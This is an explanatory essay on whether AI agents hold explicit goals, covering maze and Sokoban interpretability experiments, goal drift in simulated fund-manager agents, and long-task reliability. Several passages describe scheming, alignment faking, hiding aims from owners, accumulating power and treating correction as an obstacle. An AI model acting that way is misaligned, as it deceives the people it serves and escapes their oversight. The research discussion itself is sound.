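An AI can protect its final goal from change only if it represents that goal somewhere. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes goals into it by hand, and its designers usually can't tell from the weights what it will pursue, so researchers have had to look for its goals.

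Researchers looking for explicit goals in a network usually start with its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from each input. If some activations seem to match a goal or a plan, the researchers change them and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. They need this check because a network can carry information that it never uses.

Agents built on language models, by contrast, receive their goals as text that anyone can read, but the text may not control what the agents do.

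### A maze and a piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out whether an AI system holds explicit goals. It examined a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes to find cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if a reward follows it. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the top right corner instead.

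Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using only three distances measured in each maze, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the walk. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on its surroundings.

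The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of activations, called channels. In 11 of these, the high values tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

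One edit changed a single activation out of 32,768. Setting it to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. But the researchers couldn't send the network everywhere, and squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have tracked the cheese in other ways that the researchers hadn't found.

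This shows that the network represents where the cheese is and uses that information, but it is weaker evidence of an explicit goal. The robot that turns towards an infrared beacon also has an internal reading of the beacon's direction, and changing that reading could send the robot the wrong way. An explicit goal is something a reasoning process plans from, and the maze experiments don't show planning.

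### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a better game for finding out. The player has to move four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can push the boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a careless early move can make the puzzle impossible.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called a DRC to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The network has no built-in game model or planning procedure, yet it plays as if it plans. For example, it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its first move. This might be planning or a large collection of good habits.

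In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, these probes tried to predict the direction from which the network would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate over the first few steps of extra computing time.

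Next, Bush and colleagues tried to make the network follow a different plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the network could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or long route. Without interference, it took the short route. They edited the network's activations, adding "never" for squares on the short route and a direction for the first square of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

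| Layer of the network edited | Walking route: success | Walking route: random edit | Box route: success | Box route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were of similar size but pointed in arbitrary directions. Their results varied widely between attempts, so the first-layer gap for box routes is weaker evidence than it looks. The third-layer results are hard to explain unless the network uses these activations as a plan.

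The puzzles were simple ones made for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used their own copy of the network to test edits to single moves on difficult puzzles. They also tried to change which box the network would push next and which target it would fill.

| What the edit tried to change | Average success | Success if any one alternative worked |
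|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box moves | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player moves | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average for box directions is low partly because many of the alternatives were very bad. Edits tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into a position it could never leave. Once the editing stopped, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it, so it was working towards a solution and not just carrying out stored moves.

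The edit in the last row comes closest to editing a goal, and it almost never worked. The network may have no single place where it stores "fill this target next". But the probe for the next target was also much less accurate than the one for box directions, so the researchers may have edited the wrong thing.

### How the plan forms

A year later, some of the same researchers found a simpler way to read the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel and found that many stand for a direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means when a box is on that square, the network will push it right. Editing the box channels directly changed the next move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases. Editing the player's channels did so in 53.2 per cent, up from 20.7 per cent with the old probes.

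They also tested whether the network relied on these channels to store its plan. At each step they erased what 59 of them had carried over from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 channels that didn't seem to hold the plan reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The weights that connect the channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
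2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, going straight on where it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one with slightly higher values soon wins.

The fourth step is at least a crude comparison of alternative plans. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare plans.

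This isn't a goal stack, because the network works on routes for several boxes at once, whereas the textbook procedure descended from STRIPS finishes with the top goal first. The network can still postpone part of a plan. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some channels store the second box's move until the first box has passed.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a real example of a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They point out that the network learned to value something different from what its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the values on the network's routes don't depend on length. It usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Knowing this, the researchers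 were able to make it choose the longer of two routes.

The network's plans are explicit by any reasonable standard, but it is less clear whether its goal is. Some channels record where the targets are, and planning works backwards from those squares, which is close to reasoning from a description of where the boxes should end up. But nobody has found a representation of "all the boxes are on targets" that the network uses, and it doesn't seem to need one, because its weights start a route at every target whatever happens. The network plans how to get boxes onto targets and never evaluates whether to, because of how it is built rather than because of a statement at the bottom of a goal stack.

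### Replacing the target of a search

If engineers could find where a network's goal enters its planning, they might be able to put a better goal there. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". His plan assumes that the AI has concepts that match human ones and a general search process that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Engineers would find the search process and the AI's concept of, say, what its user intends, then connect the two so that the AI searched for ways to do what the user intends.

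Wentworth claims that this would remove the risk that training produces an AI with a different goal from the one its makers chose. He doesn't claim that it would make a superintelligent AI safe. Somebody would still have to choose the right goal, and a small mistake might be disastrous.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that advanced AI probably won't contain a search of this kind. Searching is slow, and training favours networks that get good results from limited computation. An AI that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then its behaviour depends mostly on whatever proposed those plans, not on the goal used to choose among them.

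Suppose the household robot considers ten plans each morning, and engineers replace its goal of clean floors with the goal of a happy owner. If the part that proposes plans has only learned to propose cleaning, all ten will still be cleaning plans. The robot will use its new goal to choose the one that makes its owner happiest.

Wentworth answered that a good search can produce its own shortcuts. In a maze, a program can ignore the walls and prefer squares that are nearer to the destination in a straight line. This shortcut suits mazes in general, wherever the destination is, so it would still work if the goal changed. Another commenter thought most useful shortcuts are much more specialised. The chess program Stockfish relies on rules for telling whether a move is likely to win, which would be of little use if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

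The two sides had also been imagining different kinds of AI. Shah was picturing one big search for one goal, and he saw no reason why its shortcuts wouldn't all be specific to that goal. Wentworth was picturing an AI that uses its search repeatedly on smaller problems. He wanted to replace only the target of the "outermost call", his term for the search that all the smaller ones serve. That would replace the goal at the bottom of a stack and leave the AI free to push its own subgoals. Shah agreed that such a design was plausible, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on what they had learned about their particular tasks.

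Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether people can be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could do this to an adult, even with complete access to the person's brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already accept many kinds of goals from their employers and work out how to achieve them. He added that most people act on habit most of the time, as Salamon's examples also suggest.

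The Sokoban network supports Shah's view. It does search, but it generates routes in a way that only makes sense for moving boxes to targets, and it has no obvious place to insert another goal. This is weak evidence about more general systems, because being able to change goals wouldn't improve a network that only ever plays one game.

### Goals that turned out to be reflexes

*Searching for Goals*, a later project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, used a more varied game. In Craftax, which is two-dimensional and modelled on Minecraft, a player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The project trained an agent with about five million weights for a billion steps, then used probes to look for the goal it was pursuing at each moment.

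The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's observations were accurate too. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The project concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

That conclusion seems too strong. In Craftax, the surroundings and the player's possessions often make it clear what to do next, so a probe can predict the agent's likely goal from the screen whether or not the agent has represented it. The test would have worked better in situations where two goals were equally sensible and only the agent's own state determined which one it pursued. The failed edits are better evidence, though they only rule out goals that the activations represent in a simple way.

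A second method worked much better. The project trained copies of the agent further, each with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows. It then found the weights that had changed most and copied them into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

This looks more like changing an appetite than replacing a goal. The project's interpretation is that the transplanted weights strengthen reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow, and that the agent does little long-range planning. Each set of weights was also tied to a particular activity, so there was no general slot where someone could have put a new goal.

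The maze network responds to a place it represents, the Sokoban network plans towards ends fixed by its weights, and the Craftax agent seems to act largely on reflex. All three agents are tiny by current standards, and none can be given a goal in words.

### Goals written as text

A language-model agent can hold explicit goals. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model repeatedly. Each time, the program gives the model its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model writes what to do next. The program then carries out any action the model has requested, such as a web search, and adds the result to the record. The instructions usually begin with a system prompt, a standing message from whoever set up the agent.

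Suppose the owner of the household robot asks such an agent to get the broken charging dock repaired. The agent writes a task list:

- find the dock's model number
- book a technician
- tell the owner the date

While the agent is booking the repair, the firm's website requires proof of purchase. The agent pushes a subgoal by adding "find the receipt" to its list. After searching the owner's email, it pops the subgoal by ticking it off and returns to the booking form. Every item on the list is an explicit goal in the full sense.

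The list behaves like a stack only as long as the model uses it as one. A classical planner's procedure enforces the order, but the model reads the list along with everything else in its context, and it may skip an item, reword it or mark it done too early. The list works as a reminder, much as the discs do in the Tower of Hanoi.

An agent can also pass a task to a second agent by sending it a message. If the message is "Find the receipt for the charging dock", the first agent's subgoal becomes the second agent's final goal, at the bottom of its stack. Unless the message explains what the receipt is for, the second agent has no basis for accepting a bank statement instead, though one might do.

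A person still supplies the bottom goal, as with GPS and STRIPS. Unlike those programs, though, the model has tendencies of its own from training. These aren't mentioned in the text it works from, and they may compete with the written goal.

### Measuring drift from a written goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well agents keep to a written goal. They made a language model the manager of a simulated investment fund and told it in the system prompt either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell shares. Some shares suited the profit goal and others the emissions goal.

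Then they put pressure on the agents, though no message directly told an agent to change its goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were making more money, or get emails from stakeholders who wanted better returns. It also received distracting technical questions and, once it had begun to stray from its goal, news articles praising its strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run in which nobody applied pressure:

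*drift* = *share of budget invested in line with the goal, baseline* − *same share, under pressure*

If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Any change in the other direction counted as zero, and the scores were averaged over 20 runs.

They tested four models that were released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the scores after 30 steps were high:

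| Goal in the system prompt | Direction of the pressure | Range of drift across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Towards lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | Towards higher profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

Drift fell significantly for every model when a firmer prompt described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other consideration completely. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, improved most. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

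Some of this drift may not be a failure. A human fund manager who was told to maximise profits, and then repeatedly heard from stakeholders that they cared about emissions, might reasonably conclude that the instruction was out of date. The plain prompt didn't specify whose wishes should come first. Drift fell when the firmer prompt did, which suggests that some of it came from how the model interpreted the instruction.

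### Forgetting to pop

Another part of the same study comes very close to testing a goal stack. Arike and colleagues told the agent its main goal, such as reducing emissions, but told it to pursue profits first as a temporary step towards that goal. Once the fund had grown to a certain size, the agent was supposed to return to the main goal. It had to check the size with one of its tools and notice for itself that the first phase was over.

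A program with a goal stack would handle this by pushing the profit goal, popping it when the fund reached the right size, and returning to the emissions goal underneath. The agents were less reliable. All of them drifted more when the first phase had lasted longer, though some were much worse than others. The study counted two kinds of mistake, buying more of the wrong shares and failing to sell those left over from the first phase, even though the instructions explicitly said to sell them.

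The main goal was in the system prompt the whole time, so the model can't have resumed it late because of forgetting, as people often do. Arike and colleagues found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the text got longer. After many quarters of buying profitable shares, the model's context consisted largely of examples of such purchases, and the model kept making them instead of following the written goal.

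The result is like Byrnes's habit of taking out his phone for no reason. Arike and colleagues treat it as a possible early sign of "intrinsification", in which an AI adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. Their agents' behavior doesn't show that this happened. An agent that keeps buying the same shares out of habit may not have come to value profit, and it might stop at once if someone pointed out the mistake.

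These figures are for models that are now about two years old, and newer agents may do considerably better or fail in other ways. The design of the test will probably remain useful for longer than the scores.

### Instructions against training

The drift scores are higher for the profit goal than for the emissions goal. One explanation is that training had given all four models some preference for reducing emissions, so they resisted pressure in that direction less. Such a preference would not appear in the agent's instructions or task list, but it would still affect which shares the agent bought.

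The scores can't establish this. An agent's drift score can't exceed its baseline share. If an agent with the emissions goal put only 40 per cent of its budget into suitable shares when left alone, it couldn't score more than 0.4, however badly it behaved under pressure. The emails about emissions may also have been more persuasive than the emails about profits. Since the models drifted in both directions, disposition can't be the only cause. Arike and colleagues stress that agents don't drift only towards goals they already favour.

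A cleaner experiment would test the same model under the same pressures before and after training that changed one disposition. If the model drifted further towards low emissions after being trained to care about the climate, that disposition would be the likely reason.

### Can a trained disposition write a goal?

The objection to goal stacks is that motivation is too simple to compose explicit goals. The closest thing these systems have to an innate drive is the reward used in training. It is only a number, and it does seem to shape what a network pursues without specifying it. The maze network received a reward for reaching the cheese, and learned to head for both the cheese and the corner. The Sokoban network lost points for every move, and learned to plan without counting moves. In both cases, the network learned something slightly different from what the reward favoured, just as human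 appetites differ from what natural selection favoured.

Unlike hunger, the dispositions a language model acquires in training can refer to learned concepts, because the same weights hold both and the model learns most of the concepts first. For example, a tendency to be careful can depend on what the model knows about receipts, backups or landlords.

The model also produces text. Suppose the owner asks an agent to delete old photos from a full computer. A model with a trained tendency to avoid irreversible damage might put "copy the photos to the external drive" at the top of its task list, although nobody asked for that. The tendency would then have led to a new, specific and explicit goal that the agent will plan from, whereas MADbot's battery could only activate a goal that Coddington had already written.

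Defenders of the objection could say that deliberation composed the goal and the disposition only made it attractive. Applied to a person, as in Byrnes's account, that is a substantive claim about different parts of the brain. It may have no clear meaning for a language model, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the preference. Either way, the disposition influences the task list far more directly than hunger influences a person's plans.

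Such a goal may also go against the instructions. Arike and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of models that pursued goals covertly. In the first, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, the instructions gave the models a strong goal. In the second, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, similar behaviour emerged naturally in Claude 3 Opus. The second study is more relevant because a goal that doesn't come from the instructions presumably comes from training.

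However, a goal that a model writes down isn't necessarily the one that controls its actions. Arike and colleagues measured what their agents bought and sold partly because a model's statements about its own goals and motives can be unreliable. Editing the text can test whether a written goal is in control, much as editing a network's activations can test an internal one. If the owner deletes "copy the photos to the external drive" from the list and the agent no longer makes the copy, the written goal was in control. If the agent still makes the copy, the disposition was acting directly, and the item on the list only recorded what the agent was going to do anyway.

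## What does loose coupling predict about an AI's pursuit of goals?

Someone who trusts an agent with a year of work would want to know how tightly its motivation, explicit goals and actions are coupled, and what follows from that.

Suppose two household robots each have the goal of keeping a flat in good repair for a year. In one, motivation reliably determines the goals and the goals reliably determine each action. In the other, both links often fail. That robot may set out to fix a tap and end up sweeping, or take up a goal that nothing in its motivation supports. The obvious guesses about the two robots are:

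| | Tightly coupled robot | Loosely coupled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Keeps going until it has finished | Wanders off |
| Money, tools and other resources | Gathers whatever would help | Gathers them only when it happens to feel like it |
| Attempts to change its goal | Resists them | Doesn't mind |
| Its own reasoning | Leaves the goal alone | May replace the goal |

The left column resembles the AI with one fixed goal in a wrapper. The right column is more comforting, apart from its last row, but most of it is too simple.

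### A toy model of a long task

A simple arithmetic model shows what is wrong with the first guess. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a robot's explicit goal controls each step of a plan with probability 0.99, and otherwise the robot lapses and does something else. If a lapse makes it lose the goal for good, it has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing a 100-step plan and a less than 1 per cent chance of finishing a 500-step plan.

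Now suppose the robot always recovers the goal after a lapse and tries the step again. Each step takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so 500 steps take about 505 attempts. The robot lapses as often as before, but the lapses add only about five attempts.

In between, a robot might recover from each lapse with probability *r*. If the goal controls a step with probability *p*, the robot eventually completes that step with probability

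*q* = *p* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*))

and it finishes a plan of *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*.

| Goal controls a step | Robot recovers from a lapse | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | never | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | never | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9 times in 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | always | 100% | 100%, in about 505 steps |
| 90% | always | 100% | 100%, in about 556 steps |

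The robots in the second and third rows finish nearly equally often, so cutting lapses to a tenth helps about as much as recovering from nine in ten of them. But recovery matters more in the sense that, when it is reliable, it can make up for almost any number of lapses. The robot in the last row lapses on one step in ten and still finishes every time, while the robot in the second row lapses on one step in a thousand and fails four times in ten.

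People often fail to act on their intentions, but they still finish degrees and build houses, presumably because something keeps reminding them what they were doing. A loosely coupled robot with good reminders might also finish long projects, even if it often failed to act on its goals.

The model assumes that a lapse does no damage, but a robot that leaves the tap running while it sweeps may come back to a flooded kitchen. It also assumes that one lapse doesn't make another more likely, which is sometimes false.

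### How real agents fail on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a long but very easy task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

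One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. The effect disappeared in models that had learned to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing the record helped. In effect, an agent recovers better from mistakes if it starts each step from the task rather than from its own recent behaviour.

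Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and the model never corrected them, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

However, a model that adds two numbers wrongly still has the goal of producing the total. Long tasks test both skill and coupling, so a low score alone doesn't show which failed.

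The same difficulty affects tests on more realistic work. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for agents to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Transcripts of failed runs suggested that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes and less likely to repeat failed actions.

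*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) argued that the first row of the toy model roughly fits METR's data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better over long periods. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6 per cent.

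Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. If the curve's shape parameter, *k*, is 1, the rate is constant, and if *k* is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts Hamilton's estimates of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of this kind can't establish that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the agent gets through each hour of them with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, and the probability is 0.1. The agent completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks. The failure rate never changes within any task, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because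 the agent rarely reaches the second hour of a hard task.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. In this example, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 41 per cent, the same as for a single two-hour task. If both attempts succeeded more often than that, the second hour of a task would have to be riskier than the first. Zhao found this pattern in all five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so it is still unclear whether agents get better or worse during a task.

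Agents can now complete longer tasks. The best model in Ord's 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. Either coupling has tightened or loose coupling is less of an obstacle than the first guess suggests.

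### Does a failing agent still have an aim?

An agent that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time may not be pursuing any goal very consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how models fail. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

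*error* = *bias*² + *variance*

*incoherence* = *variance* / *error*

Suppose a robot is meant to stop at a charger, but its average stopping point is 30 metres north of it, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Its squared bias is 900 and its variance is 100, so its incoherence is 0.1. A better robot's average stopping point is 10 metres from the charger, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. Its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 400, so it has half the total error of the first robot but an incoherence of 0.8. The first robot looks as if it is heading for something else, while the second looks clumsy.

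Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. In his survey, one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and a university may seem less coherent than an ant partly because it does more things.

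The 2026 experiments are more direct. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

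The effect of size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep following it.

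Averaging several attempts reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance was inversely proportional to group size. For the clumsy robot, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 400 to 100 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But averaging isn't possible when an attempt has effects that can't be undone, such as a flooded kitchen. A larger reasoning budget also made most models slightly more coherent, but this effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short attempts.

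Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The result is evidence against picturing every failing agent as tightly coupled. It is weaker evidence about dangerous goals, because most of the tasks had a right answer and the researchers didn't think these models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing.

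The measure also compares separate runs. Suppose that on one day in ten a robot decides to go to the harbour and gets past every obstacle to reach it. Most of its errors would count as variance, but on those days it would behave like an agent with a firm goal.

### Weak will and the pursuit of resources

Scott Alexander predicts in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that we may get weak-willed AI before single-minded AI. He reasons that training will first produce something like instincts or reflexes, and only later a planner on top of them. At first the planner will be worse than the reflexes at most things, so training will favour acting on the reflexes. As the planner improves, it should control behaviour more often, but in some situations a reflex may still override the AI's plan.

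The Craftax agent seems to act largely on reflex, so it could be an example of the early stage. Language models may not follow the same order, since they learn from text full of other people's plans before developers train them to act. Even so, the agents that kept buying the wrong shares after instructions to stop behaved much as Alexander describes.

Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in a report on whether AIs might behave well during training in order to gain power later. In "clean" goal-directedness, an AI has a goal slot and a separate engine that can pursue whatever goal is in it. In "messy" goal-directedness, its behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell goals from skills. He admits that the distinction isn't fully clear to him, and he places people somewhere between the two, because they can plan for almost any task that someone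 describes to them but also take a cookie because they walked past the jar.

Training could favour either heuristics or explicit planning. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules could fail in another market. An AI that only has to do one job quickly may therefore rely on heuristics, while one that has to do many unfamiliar jobs needs more explicit planning. Since people want AI that can do almost anything, heuristics alone are unlikely to be enough.

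Carlsmith points out that an agent whose goal-directedness is messy can still seek power, as people do. The second guess about the loose robot is therefore not very reassuring. An agent can also keep resources after dropping the goal it gathered them for. If the robot saves money for a new boiler and then loses interest, it still has the money when it later wants better brushes. An agent that never stays with a goal for long could gradually become powerful, provided it doesn't spend or discard what it gains.

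Loose coupling should make long deceptions harder. Carlsmith imagines two people applying for work on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to donate his wages to help them, while Fred doesn't care about animals and loves the work. Bob will probably do the job less well, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he is willing to handle the animals. An AI whose values affect its work in a similar way might find it difficult to pretend to have other values.

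The toy model gives another reason. Recovery doesn't help if a single lapse ends the plan, as it might for a robot that has to hide its real aim from its owner. If the robot lapsed on 1 per cent of steps and each lapse exposed it, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 steps. But a lapse wouldn't expose the robot if its owner mistook it for an ordinary error, which might easily happen.

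### Would a loose agent become tighter?

An agent that works against itself wastes resources, and this may push it towards coherence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership to get morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first.

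If the program prefers having the money to wasting it, it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and a competitor that doesn't waste money may replace it. Grace expects the repaired program to want much the same things as before and to pursue them more effectively, which would make it more goal-directed.

Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour is consistent with maximising something. Even a creature that lies on the ground and twitches could have a preference for exactly those twitches. Grace answers that what matters is what is going on inside. She imagines two parked cars. The couple in one are happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they do.

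Shah accepts that this can explain how a system with weak goals comes to have strong ones. But he doubts that an intelligent system must have even weak goals to begin with, because nothing in the mathematics shows this. A system could be very useful by predicting the consequences of plans and explaining them to people, without choosing the plan that scores best. Grace also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has evidently been too weak to make people coherent over hundreds of thousands of years.

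One AI safety researcher argues that being good at long tasks is nearly the same property as wanting things, if wanting only means steering back towards some target after each obstacle. Many surprises will come up during a task that takes months. An agent that changed its target after each one would never finish, so an agent that does finish must behave, to some extent, as if it wants something.

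The toy model represents the ability to steer back as recovery. The argument therefore implies that a loosely coupled agent can do long tasks only if it has some reliable way of returning to its target. This seems right, but something outside the agent can supply the target. An ordinary program can keep showing a language model the user's instructions, and an owner can ask the robot every morning whether it has fixed the tap. The robot and its reminders together may then steer steadily towards a repaired tap, although the robot alone would not.

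The same researcher adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. This matters because an agent that has become good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to correct it as another obstacle.

### Changing a loosely held goal

The third guess was that a loosely coupled robot wouldn't resist a change to its goal. It may be less likely to foresee the change and plan against it, since doing so requires an explicit goal that controls its actions for long enough. But a robot can be hard to correct even if it doesn't resist.

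In Carlsmith's messy case, the robot may have no goal slot for its owner to edit. Training would have to change many of the robot's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention at once, and a small adjustment might not redirect its skills to the new goal at all.

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) recommends building AI with many independent goals that compete, as people's do. The agent would switch goals when it had achieved one, when something blocked it or when a more important opportunity appeared. Its ability to suppress its other goals would also weaken as it worked on one, making it increasingly likely to switch. This should keep it from pursuing anything obsessively. A badly described goal would do less harm as one of many, an argument close to Loosemore's case for many weak constraints.

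Muraven admits that such an agent would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and probably less efficient. In the toy model, these drawbacks might be acceptable. A robot that divides its time equally between four jobs and always returns to each can still finish all four, though each will take about four times as long as it would alone.

A more serious drawback of the proposal is that bad goals might be hard to correct. Muraven expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail, because its behaviour depends on how all its goals interact. He counts this as a strength because it makes the system stable. But an agent trained too firmly never to hurt anyone might refuse to give an injection, to use his example, and on his account its designers couldn't easily fix that afterwards. He reports no experiments with an artificial system, so it is unknown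 whether competing goals would be this hard to change.

### Reasoning towards a new goal

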